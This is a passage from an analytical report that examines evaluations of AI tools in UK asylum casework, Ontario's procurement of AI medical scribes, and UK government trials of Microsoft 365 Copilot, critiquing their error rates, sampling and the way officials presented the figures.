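An asylum caseworker decides whether a claimant has good reason to fear persecution. Much of the evidence is in the claimant's interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more. The caseworker reads it alongside the Home Office's notes on conditions in the claimant's country. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a large language model to condense the transcript into a short summary. The Asylum Policy Search tool finds and summarises the relevant country notes through a chat window.

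The Home Office piloted both tools on real claims, each with a comparison group. The figures below come from its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), a short research note.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
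| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies used | 26 of 60 | 39 of 50 |
| Interviews with users | 11 | 10 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The department ran each pilot in two decision-making units, which it chose because they were available, not because they were typical. It did not publish how it divided caseworkers and claims between the groups with and without the tool, or whether each unit contained both groups. If only one unit had the tool, any other difference between the units would look like an effect of the tool.

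Participants logged information on their own cases. Afterwards the department surveyed and interviewed the users, and reviewers checked the quality of a small sample of decisions from both groups. Only 6 of 45 people answered a second survey about the summaries, so the department left it out.

Caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. That implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The policy search tool saved caseworkers about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 minutes while they wrote the decision.

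These averages are self-reported, and the Home Office published no confidence intervals for them. The number of logged cases is also small, at about three per person in each eight-week phase of the summaries pilot. Either the caseworkers had few suitable cases or they logged only some of them, and users may have been more likely to log cases where the tool had helped.

Removing the faulty summaries may also have exaggerated the time saved. The claims behind them went back to the ordinary process, while the comparison group kept all its claims. Suppose the tool failed mainly on long, complicated interviews that take twice as long to review. If such interviews made up 9% of the comparison group's claims, they would add about 6 minutes to its average. About a quarter of the 23-minute saving would then come from excluding slower claims from the tool's group, rather than from the summaries.

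The Home Office also did not say whether the 23-minute saving allows for the specialists' time. They checked about 1.1 summaries for each one that a caseworker used, so if their time was left out, a check had to take less than 21 minutes for the pilot to save time overall. Checking for missing information means going through the transcript, which took caseworkers without the tool 72 minutes, so the pilot may well have used more staff time than it saved. If the checks were only part of testing, that extra time would not recur, but the 23 minutes would then be the saving from a process in which nobody screens the summaries.

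### The 9% that no caseworker saw

The specialists judged 9% of the summaries to be inaccurate or incomplete, but the Home Office did not publish how many they read. If the 334 logged cases were all the cases with an approved summary, the specialists read about 367 summaries and rejected 33, which gives a confidence interval of 6% to 12%. If caseworkers left many cases unlogged, the specialists read more summaries and the interval is narrower.

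The department did not publish what the specialists treated as a fault, how many of the faults were hallucinations, or whether two specialists would have rejected the same summaries. It counted faulty summaries rather than individual faults, so a summary with a wrong date could have counted the same as one that left out an episode of torture. Caseworkers who take their own notes from a 50-page transcript also miss things, but nobody measured how often, so there was no human baseline.

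The 9% is therefore a rough estimate of how often the tool fails before anyone checks its work. How often a fault would reach a decision depends on what caseworkers catch, and in the pilot they could catch only faults the specialists had missed. The department could have tested caseworkers without putting any claimant at risk. It could have mixed the rejected summaries with sound ones, given them to caseworkers along with transcripts of claims that were already closed, and counted how many faults they found.

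The tool's summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. Caseworkers who doubted a statement therefore had to search the transcript for it. Omissions were even harder to find, because nothing in the summary showed that something was missing.

Users had mixed views of the summaries that passed. The published percentages come from 26 people:

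- 20 said the summary helped them to understand the case quickly (77%).
- 17 would go on using the tool (65%).
- 11 thought it gave them the right amount of information (42%).
- 6 were not fully confident in what it told them (23%).

The other 34 users in that phase did not reply, so the number with doubts could have been from 6 to 40 of the 60.

The Home Office reported users' opinions of the policy search tool but no expert marking of its answers. Users found the information and references sufficient for 82% of their queries. Of the 39 survey respondents, about 31 were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately and two were not. User confidence is a poor substitute for expert marking because confident users have less reason to check the original notes.

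### Decision quality and reliance on the tool

Reviewers found similar proportions of "sustained" decisions with and without the summaries, and none of their reasons for failing a decision concerned the tool. The Home Office concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed decisions. It did not publish the proportions or the number of decisions reviewed.

Even a review of every logged case would have been a crude test. The reviewers used Calibre, the department's system for recording quality checks. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the chief inspector of borders and immigration, gives Calibre scores for the year to March 2025, a period that covers the pilots. Assessors rated 51% of sampled decisions satisfactory, 42% unsatisfactory but with the correct outcome, and 7% wrong.

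If "sustained" means satisfactory, chance could produce a gap of up to 11 percentage points between groups of 334 and 95 decisions. If it means that the outcome was correct, chance could produce a gap of up to about 6 points. In that case, the share of wrong decisions could have risen from 7% to nearly 13% without being distinguishable from chance, and a dip-sample could have missed an even larger rise.

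Calibre scores are also questionable. For the year to October 2025, the inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory and the Home Office 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the figures. The first-line assessors are technical specialists, as were the people who screened the pilot's summaries. Senior caseworkers checked a sample of these specialists' assessments of decisions and found only 38% of the assessments satisfactory.

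The department checked for over-reliance by asking users about it. None of the 11 people interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, or that it could, since it replaced no stage of the process. That result is compatible with as many as 24% of all users feeling influenced. A larger weakness is that people often can't tell what has influenced them. A caseworker who reads the summary first may search the transcript for the events it mentions and miss one it left out. Researchers can test for this directly by planting errors in summaries and counting how many the reviewers find.

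The department checked for bias and found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it acknowledged that the numbers were too small to test every group.

### How the figures travelled

The day before it published the evaluation, the Home Office announced that it would roll out the tools. It said in a press release that they could save "up to an hour per case", according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*. The hour is the sum of 23 and 37 minutes, which were measured on different people in different offices. The evaluation recommended fixing the tools' limitations before a full roll-out and said the department would need a larger sample to judge value for money.

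On 29 April 2025, the day the evaluation came out, the minister Angela Eagle told LBC radio that the tools could cut "nearly half" of the time spent searching policy notes and "nearly a third" of the time spent summarising cases. The second figure is the 32% from the pilot, but the evaluation gives no percentage for the first. *The Home Office's new “ChatGPT-style” LLM tool is riddled with mistakes*, an article by Campbell, a member of the campaign group Foxglove, reports her remarks and a government briefing to journalists that AI would save "44 years of time". Saving an hour on each of 70,000 cases would come to about 44 working years of 1,600 hours, so this figure may be the hour saved per case multiplied by a large number of claims.

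Foxglove's main figure was the 9%, and Campbell asked whether "faulty information in one in ten cases" could really count as small. The figure is right, but using it this way assumes that caseworkers would catch none of the faults. The pilot doesn't support that assumption, or the one made by ministers, who relied on a human making the decision and assumed that caseworkers would catch the faults that mattered.

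Another survey figure changed as it was repeated. In the survey, 42% of users thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reported that less than half said it gave them "the correct information". Campbell then cited Context for the claim that half of the caseworkers said it gave them incorrect information. The 15 users counted in that claim may have thought the summaries too long or too short, and the survey result does not show that any of them found a mistake.

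A year later, in April 2026, an MP asked what assessment the department had made of error rates and validation methods for AI in asylum casework. The minister Alex Norris replied with the department's own pilot figures (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). Under "Error Rates" he gave the 9% and also the 23% of users who were not fully confident, which is not an error rate. Under validation he described the logging of cases, which recorded how staff used the tool but did not check any summary against a transcript. He added that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods.

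Open Rights Group, the digital rights organisation that pressed the issue hardest, commissioned a legal opinion, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, and published it in March 2026. The lawyers called the 9% figure "worryingly high" given the possible consequences of a wrong refusal. They objected that the Home Office had not published the level of accuracy it considered adequate, and that claimants could not see or correct the summaries. They thought sharing the summaries would also help the department, because claimants or their advisers could point out errors. The Home Office held that it did not need to tell claimants about the tool, since caseworkers still had to review the full transcript.

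The lawyers wrote that if a caseworker has to read the whole transcript to confirm the summary, it is hard to see how the tool saves any time. They suspected that caseworkers would rely on the summaries instead. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence.

The pilot's times are consistent with both faster reading and skimming. At 49 minutes for a 50-page transcript, a caseworker spends about a minute on each page, which is fast but possible. Some users also described the summary as a refresher, and a person returning to a familiar case may read faster with one. But a caseworker who skimmed half the pages could also take 49 minutes. Records of how long each transcript was open and which pages the caseworker reached would help distinguish the two.

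The department judged decision quality by comparing the results of quality reviews in the two groups, so the lawyers were less justified in writing that it had merely compared outcomes. Their wider complaint holds, because nobody checked whether the decisions reflected all the relevant facts in the interviews.

Outsiders cannot check the pilot's details. The Home Office refused a Freedom of Information Act request for material on the evaluation of the pilots. On 8 June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on such refusals, sided with the department (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)). The decision rests on two exemptions, for the formulation of government policy and for information supplied in confidence. The withheld records may include the number of summaries, the specialists' marking rules and the time they spent.

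### The roll-out

The policy search tool reached all decision-making units by July 2025. Tuckett's inspectors found that its "effectiveness and reliability were varied". Of the 252 caseworkers who answered their survey that summer, 95 had used it. Of the 138 who gave a view on whether the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, 72 agreed and 21 disagreed. Of the 137 who gave a view on whether the tools had made them more productive, 55 agreed and 38 disagreed.

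The survey responses were lukewarm for a tool that had saved 37 minutes a case in the pilot. But the survey came early, and its questions covered every AI tool, including others that 38 of the caseworkers had used. The inspectors also found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in decision letters and interviews.

Accounts conflict on when the summaries came into use. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reported a plan for full roll-out by January 2026. On 13 April 2026 Norris told MPs that the tool was due that month, and on 20 April that it was not yet in operation. On 28 April he said in one answer that the summaries had become operational the day before, and in another that they were "not yet fully operational".

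The answers are consistent if the tool went live on 27 April and then spread from office to office. Computing reported that a senior civil servant had already said deployment would take several months. In October 2026, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* dated the start of the roll-out to all caseworkers to April, and by then the Home Office was describing both tools as part of ordinary casework. The summaries can therefore safely be treated as live since late April 2026, though the Home Office has not disclosed how many it produces.

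### Checks on live summaries

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), an Open Rights Group report based on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and information requests, contains the first error figures from real use. Between April and July 2026, the department's subject experts reviewed 203 summaries, passing 139 and failing 45 (22%). The replies do not account for the other 19. Summaries that fail, or that a reviewer flags, go to a second review. Of the 56 that had a second review, 30 failed it, or 15% of the original sample.

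Open Rights Group called both rates "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. If the experts picked the 203 at random, which is unconfirmed, the intervals are 17% to 28% for the first review's 22% and 11% to 20% for the second's 15%. Chance could then just about explain the gap between 9% and 15%, but not the gap between 9% and 22%.

The marking rules had changed, however. In the pilot, specialists could reject a summary for missing information alone. Under the new rules, which Illingworth quotes from a Home Office reply, a summary fails only if the experts find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for factual consistency. They also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not fail it. Some incomplete summaries that the pilot would have rejected therefore pass, and some accurate but unhelpful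 ones that it might have accepted fail. The figures don't show whether the tool has got worse, but the department's own experts, using its own test, found at least one summary in seven unfit for use.

Critics put more emphasis on the share of cases the experts checked, only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000, as the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reported. That estimate is four times the number of cases the department handles in an average month. It is probably too high for summaries, because the whole queue for a first decision held about 62,000 cases in September 2025. As with the Canadian test calls, the precision of the error rate depends on the number checked, 203, rather than on the percentage. The percentage does matter for protection against faulty summaries. In the pilot, the specialists stopped every faulty summary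 they found, whereas now nearly all summaries go to caseworkers without an expert having read them.

The effect of a bad summary depends on whether the caseworker notices it. Caseworkers can report one only through an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. At a 15% failure rate, even 2,000 summaries in that time would have included 300 unfit ones. Caseworkers may have noticed many faults and worked around them without reporting them, so the seven reports do not show how many they caught. The department will therefore not learn the tool's error rate from the inbox.

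The policy search gets less checking than the summaries. In April 2026 Norris told MPs that subject experts were still testing it. By August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped.

Open Rights Group also questioned whether the tools save time. From April 2026, caseworkers made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. Without a comparison group, these figures are weak evidence about the tools, because staff turnover or a change in the mix of claims could also have slowed decisions. Still, decisions overall have not yet become faster, despite the minutes saved in the pilot.

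The April 2025 evaluation recommended a full evaluation after deployment, but the Home Office had not published one by late October 2026. A spokesperson told WIRED that month that the department regularly monitors the tools and has "already committed to publishing updated evaluations on their roll out" (Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026)). The Home Office plans no independent audit. The borders inspectorate is choosing its inspections for 2027 and has asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools, but it has not confirmed that it will inspect them.

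## Ontario's purchase of AI note-taking software for doctors

The Canadian province of Ontario approved 20 AI note-taking products for doctors, although its evaluators had found errors in the notes from every one. The errors lowered the vendors' scores by a few points. By contrast, the Home Office's specialists had kept the faulty summaries they found away from caseworkers.

### What an AI scribe does

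An AI scribe records a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts the medical note. Dictation software only turns speech into text. A scribe also picks out what is medically relevant and puts it in the right fields of the patient's record, according to CPSO, which regulates Ontario's doctors and encourages them to use scribes. The doctor is supposed to correct the draft before it enters the record.

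An AI scribe may transcribe speech incorrectly, or transcribe it correctly and then add, drop or change something when it writes the note. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) reports two errors that a Toronto geriatrician caught in his notes. The scribe had recorded that a patient from Iran came from Iraq, and that a patient who had two drinks a week did not drink.

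Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, chose the vendors with help from the health ministry, the agency Ontario Health and OntarioMD, a subsidiary of the Ontario Medical Association. The list of approved vendors took effect on 27 April 2025 for three years, according to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*. Doctors may buy products that are not on the list. But AI scribes generally fall outside Canada's rules for medical devices, as a participant noted at a meeting summarised in C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026). For many doctors, the province's test was therefore probably the main official check on whether a scribe's notes were accurate.

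OntarioMD had reported that doctors and nurse practitioners who use an AI scribe spend 70% to 90% less time on paperwork, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*.

### Two recordings for every vendor

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (May 2026) describes how the purchase worked. Vendors first declared that their products met a list of requirements, such as producing comprehensive notes. Those that did went on to a scored stage, which included a test. Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings of a consultation. The vendors ran them through their own software and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether each note was accurate and complete.

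The auditors read the comments that the province's evaluators had written during the purchase, and counted the products with each kind of error. The people running the purchase therefore had this information before they approved any vendor. Some news reports, including TVN24's *Miało pomagać, jest zagrożeniem. AI wprowadza w błąd lekarzy*, incorrectly said that the auditors had tested the scribes.

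Each of the 20 approved vendors submitted two notes, for a total of 40. The last column below is calculated from the auditors' counts.

| Error | Products with the error | Notes with the error |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated content | 9 of 20 | 9 to 18 of 40 (23% to 45%) |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 | 12 to 24 of 40 (30% to 60%) |
| Missing key details about mental health | 17 of 20, including 6 in both notes | 23 of 40 (58%) |

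The fabrications included referrals to therapy and blood tests that nobody on the recording had mentioned. Some notes said "no masses found", or that the patient was anxious, when the conversation had covered neither. Someone reading the record later would take "no masses found" to mean that a doctor had examined the patient.

The auditors' percentages are shares of products. The 60% for wrong drugs means that 12 of the 20 products got a drug wrong in at least one of two notes. It does not mean that a patient has a 60% chance of having the wrong drug recorded. For mental health, the exact rate per note can be calculated. 11 products missed details in one note and 6 in both, so 23 of the 40 notes were faulty. For fabrications and drugs, the auditors did not publish how many products failed twice, so the rate per note can only be given as a range. If only one of the recordings mentioned a prescription,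 12 of the 20 notes in which a drug error was possible contained one.

The number of products found to make errors also depends on how many recordings each one is tested on. A scribe that fabricates something in 5% of its notes has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in two recordings, and about a 64% chance in 20. With enough recordings, every product would fail. Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, compared six scribes for primary care and found omissions from all six, yet rated every product's medical notes good or excellent.

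Two recordings are far too few to judge a single product. Eleven products fabricated nothing in their two notes, but a product with that result could still be fabricating content in as many as 78% of its notes (the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit, from solving (1 − r)² = 0.05). A product that fabricated content in a quarter of its notes would produce two notes without fabrications about 56% of the time.

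The 40 notes describe only two conversations, so they are weaker evidence than notes from 40 separate conversations would be. If an actor mumbled the name of a drug, many products would get it wrong for the same reason. Both conversations also evidently touched on mental health, which many consultations do not, so the 58% applies at most to visits where mental health comes up.

The vendors made their notes offline with no evaluator watching, and the auditors warned that a vendor could have run a recording several times or altered the notes. A scribe that fabricates something in a quarter of its notes would have a 98% chance of producing at least one note without fabrications in three attempts. But 12 vendors submitted a note with a wrong drug, which anyone comparing the notes with the recordings would have noticed, so most of them probably submitted their first attempt.

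Like most prepared inputs, the recordings may have been easier to handle than real consultations. Supply Ontario asked vendors to describe how they controlled bias, for example against patients with certain accents, but did not ask for test results. No doctors wrote notes from the same recordings, so there was no human baseline.

### Twenty points out of 530

Supply Ontario scored each vendor out of 530 points and approved those with at least 371, or 70%. The auditors published the criteria and the average score of the 20 approved vendors.

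| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 |
| Security controls | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract unchanged | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

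The evaluators marked vendors down for errors, but the average approved vendor lost only 8 points this way. It earned 12 points for accuracy, and without them it would have scored 393 and still passed.

No criterion had a minimum score. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy could still pass with 371 of the other 510 points, or 73%. In theory, a vendor that scored zero for accuracy, bias and security could pass with 371 of the remaining 407. A vendor with no presence in Ontario needed full marks on everything else, because local presence was worth 159 of the 530 points, which left exactly the 371 needed to pass. The province may have good reasons to favour local companies, but a vendor's location doesn't affect the accuracy of its notes.

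Supply Ontario argues that the mandatory and scored criteria together gave enough weight to accuracy, bias, security and privacy. But the mandatory stage relied on the vendors' own declarations, so it could not have caught a product that wrote bad notes. The security checks had the same weakness. Eleven of the 20 vendors submitted no outside audit report or certification, though all of them declared that they had the necessary documents.

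Giving accuracy more weight would not have helped much by itself, because with two recordings per vendor, chance largely decides which products look accurate. A better test would first need more recordings. If a scribe produced 5 faulty notes out of 100, the interval for its true error rate would be 2% to 11%. For one with 20 faulty notes, it would be 13% to 29%, so the evaluators could tell the two apart. A minimum accuracy score would then have a real effect. If Supply Ontario had required 70% on accuracy, as it did overall, a vendor with the average score of 12 out of 20 would have failed.

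Doctors who relied on the list did not see these scores. In February 2026, after the auditors had finished their fieldwork, Supply Ontario's *Ontario AI Scribe Program* (2026) was still offering clinicians a "safe, secure, and vetted tool". Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, Ontario family doctors who use scribes, argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (2026) that the press had focused on hallucinations and overlooked the agency's bigger failing, its reliance on vendors' statements about themselves.

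### Recommendations and replies

The auditors addressed their recommendations on scribes to Supply Ontario, which rejected one point outright and hedged several others.

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
|---|---|
| Give accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight | Disagrees |
| Set minimum scores for them | Agrees, for future AI purchases |
| Require live demonstrations | Agrees, and "will consider" using them |
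| Have the software make doctors confirm that they have reviewed each note | Agrees to work out with vendors whether future purchases can include this |
| Ask for evidence of bias testing, or test for bias itself | Agrees, and will require vendors' results |
| Obtain outside security reports from every vendor each year | Agrees, and says current contracts already include one such report |

Supply Ontario wrote that the promised minimum scores were meant to emphasise security and privacy controls, and did not mention accuracy. Its reply on the doctor sign-off covers only future purchases. OntarioMD already advised doctors to check every note, but the software did not have to record that they had. A sign-off would create that record, though a doctor could confirm a note without reading it.

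Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, said that the errors arose only while the province was testing the scribes and that doctors always review the notes, CJME reported. The errors did come from a test, but the province then approved the products that made them. In the same reply, Crawford said that doctors already using scribes save five to seven hours a week, which is well above some measurements. Glauser cites a study of five US academic medical centres in which scribes cut documentation time by 16 minutes for every eight hours of patient care, or 80 minutes over 40 hours of patient care.

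The two ministries involved said that about 5,000 Ontario doctors use AI scribes and that nobody has reported harm to a patient, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because somebody would have to notice the harm, trace it to a line in an old note, and find out that a scribe had written the line.

Critics said the audit described old software, since its tests took place in 2024. Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026) that it was "not news" that scribes of that period hallucinated, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped build a scribe, made both points to Glauser. Bolu Ogunyemi, president of the Canadian Medical Association,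 compared the doctor's duty to checking a medical student's notes.

The point about age is fair, because the auditors' counts can't show how the same products perform now. But the approved list runs until April 2028, so it matters whether the province has tested the newer versions, and neither critic offered error rates for them. The point about review is a weaker criticism of the audit, because the auditors reported OntarioMD's advice on manual review and proposed the sign-off to strengthen it. In *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* (2026), an article for the think tank CCPA, Pettigrew and Longhurst reach the opposite conclusion from the doctors' leaders, arguing that review by a clinician does not guarantee accuracy.

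Little has visibly changed in how Ontario buys the software. The government says it has already acted on some of the audit's recommendations, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. The auditors will check progress after two and five years. The first check will be in 2028, about when the current vendor list is due to expire. In January 2026, before the audit came out, Supply Ontario (2026) invited more vendors to apply, but it excluded those already on the list, so that round did not retest them. Ontario's privacy commissioner has published guidance and a checklist for AI scribes (Legal 500, *AI Procurement In Healthcare*, 2026), and Supply Ontario has promised to review the commissioner's guidelines.

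A national programme run by Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded organisation, showed that live demonstrations are practical. Its advisers took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations before the programme offered funded licences to up to 10,000 clinicians.

### Error rates per note

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of AI-drafted notes that contained an error, using real appointments at UC Davis Health, a hospital system in California. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They checked 356 drafts from their own appointments, usually on the same day, and rated how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected.

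| Problem in the draft | Notes | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission of something the doctor would have included | 64 | 18% | 14% to 22% |
| Hallucination | 41 | 11.5% | 9% to 15% |
| Real information included by mistake or attributed to the wrong person | 33 | 9.3% | 7% to 13% |
| Any error with a risk of serious harm | 19 | 5.3% | 3% to 8% |

These rates are lower than Ontario's partly because they are shares of notes, while Ontario's is a share of products. If each of the 20 Ontario products had fabricated something in 11.5% of its notes, evaluators checking two notes per product would have found fabrications in about 4 products, but they found them in 9. The remaining gap could mean that the products were worse than the Californian one, the recordings were harder, or the evaluators were stricter.

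The Californian doctors may also have missed errors. They had volunteered to try the scribe, judged drafts of their own appointments partly from memory, and had no second reader. They completed only 57% of the reviews the project had asked for, and their choice of which drafts to review could have raised or lowered the rates.

Even at a rate of 5.3%, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would have to find and correct about one draft with a serious error every day. The errors that doctors rated as serious included an instruction to start aspirin that was not part of the plan, a false statement that a patient had diabetes, and a CT scan missing from the note. In a separate set of 960 notes, doctors left 15% of the drafts unchanged. That doesn't by itself show carelessness, because 68% of the drafts in the quality check had nothing wrong with them.

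Newer products still make errors, although the best evidence comes from replayed consultations rather than live clinics. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and collected 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. One AI model searched the notes for possible errors. Two models then checked each of the more important ones against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they defensibly could, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error survived this process in 31.3% of the notes (interval 27% to 36%). Two clinicians checked samples of these errors and upheld 32 of 33.

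Many of the errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the three scribes also invented physical examinations in telephone consultations. The scribes sometimes made up a name or a date because the set-up gave them no access to a patient record. Excluding these errors lowers the rate to 24.8%.

Fox and colleagues also found that between 28% and 97% of the notes in their sample contained an error, depending on the marking standard. When they gave the same model a lenient instruction instead of the strict one, the share of candidate errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79%. Their figure of 31.3% is close to the Californian one, where 32% of drafts had some problem, but the two groups used such different marking rules that comparing them doesn't establish whether scribes improved between 2024 and 2026.

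Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite an AI scribe vendor's study that found hallucinations in 31% of its product's notes and in 20% of the notes doctors wrote for the same visits. The vendor was grading its own product, with a single yes/no question. HealthDay (2026) reported that in a US Veterans Health Administration study, raters gave notes from 11 AI scribes lower quality scores than notes by 18 people in all five standard cases. If Supply Ontario had asked a few doctors to write notes from its two recordings, it would have learned whether they also missed the mental-health details that 17 of the 20 products it tested left out.

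## Microsoft 365 Copilot in UK government departments

When UK government departments tried out Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024, they mostly asked staff how much time it had saved them, whereas Ontario's evaluators graded what the AI scribes had written. Copilot is an assistant that uses large language models and works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams. It drafts text, summarises meetings and emails, and searches the files its user is allowed to open.

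The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (June 2025) found that staff at the 12 organisations in the trial reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But in August one of the 12, the Department for Business and Trade, published *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), which found no robust evidence that the time saved had made its staff more productive.

| | Cross-government trial | Department for Business and Trade |
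|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 September–31 December 2024 | October–December 2024, with interviews and observed tasks in early 2025 |
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Main evidence | 7,115 survey replies | 300 one-week diaries |
| Other evidence | 5 focus groups, usage data | 19 people interviewed, 11 observed |
| How staff reported time saved | One estimate of the daily total | Two times for each task, with Copilot and without |
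| False information | Users had concerns, no figure | 22% had noticed some |
| Productivity | Could not tell how staff spent the saved time | No robust evidence of a gain, but little data collected |

### Minutes reported in surveys and diaries

The cross-government survey, sent near the end of the trial, asked people to pick their average daily time saving from a list of ranges between "none or less than 5 minutes" and "more than an hour". Analysts replaced each range with its midpoint and counted the top one as 60 minutes. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving, and more than a third reported saving over half an hour a day. The survey had no comparison group, and nobody checked the estimates against measured times.

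The 36% of licence holders who replied were probably keener on Copilot than the rest. Only 2% had never used it, whereas about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month. Usage at the Department for Business and Trade also casts doubt on 26 minutes a day as the average saving for all licence holders. Its licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions in 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, each action would have to save 23 minutes, which summarising a long meeting might do but rewording an email would not.

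The department asked its licence holders to keep a diary for one week in November. For each use of Copilot, they recorded how long the task took, how long they thought it would have taken without it, whether they had used the output, and whether they would have done the task at all otherwise. If the answer to either of the last two questions was no, the analysts counted the time spent as a loss. For example, if someone spent 20 minutes producing an image that would have taken two hours by hand, but nobody needed the image, the analysts counted a loss of 20 minutes rather than a saving of 100.

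| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising research | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Transcribing or summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The department did not publish a daily total, but multiplying each average by the number of tasks gives one. Before the corrections, the estimated saving for the 300 diarists was about 4.6 hours each that week. After the corrections, it was about 2 hours, or 24 minutes a working day. That is almost the same as the cross-government figure, so the two reports differ less in their estimates of time saved than in their conclusions about its value.

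The corrections may go too far for new tasks, because the method counts all the time spent on them as a loss. A ten-minute brainstorming session that would not otherwise have happened could well be worth the time.

### How a reported saving can differ from a real one

These savings all depend on guesses about how long the tasks would have taken without Copilot. Some diarists entered minutes as hours or combined several tasks, and the analysts removed the entries they judged to be wrong. Respondents to the cross-government survey had a harder task, because they had to estimate their average daily saving over weeks of work they had not been timing.

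The guesses also came mainly from volunteers. The Department for Business and Trade sensibly gave about 30% of its licences to randomly chosen staff and the rest to people who asked for one, but volunteers wrote 82% of the diaries. Roughly 35% of volunteers returned a diary, compared with 18% of the random group. The department found no difference in satisfaction between the two groups, so it left the results unweighted. But that comparison covers only the randomly chosen staff who filled in a diary, and they may have liked Copilot more than those who didn't. Participants who hoped to keep their licence also had a reason to rate Copilot generously.

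Checking Copilot's output reduces the time saved, by an amount that depends on the task. Diarists said that checking took less time than usual for 51% of emails, but more time than usual for 30% of presentations. Some interviewees did not check everything, especially work they were not going to share. Skipping checks makes the recorded saving larger, and if an error gets through, the diary does not include the time somebody else later spends on it.

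The cross-government survey did not ask separately about unused outputs or tasks that people did only because they had Copilot. In the diaries, correcting for these removed more than half of the reported time saving. The same proportional cut would reduce the survey's 26 minutes a day to about 11, although respondents may already have allowed for some of the wasted effort when estimating a daily total.

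Saving time does not automatically increase output. Some of the department's interviewees used the time for policy work, and others for training or a lunchtime walk, which would not show up in a count of work done. Six colleagues without licences told the department they had seen no productivity improvement in the people who had them. Six people are weak evidence, and the evaluators wrote that productivity had not been a key aim. Markson's phrase in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*, "no evidence of productivity benefits", is therefore accurate, but it doesn't mean the department looked hard and found none. Measuring productivity would have meant counting something staff produce, such as letters answered or cases closed, in teams with and without Copilot. The Home Office's asylum pilots did have a comparison group, but their time figures were also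 self-reported.

### Eleven people on a shared screen

To check the diaries, the department watched 11 people, six with Copilot and five without, do invented office tasks in February and March 2025. Some analysed a spreadsheet and put the results on a slide for senior staff. The others summarised two reports and wrote a short email about them. A second analyst scored the work from 1 to 5 without knowing which of it came from Copilot users.

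| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising two reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
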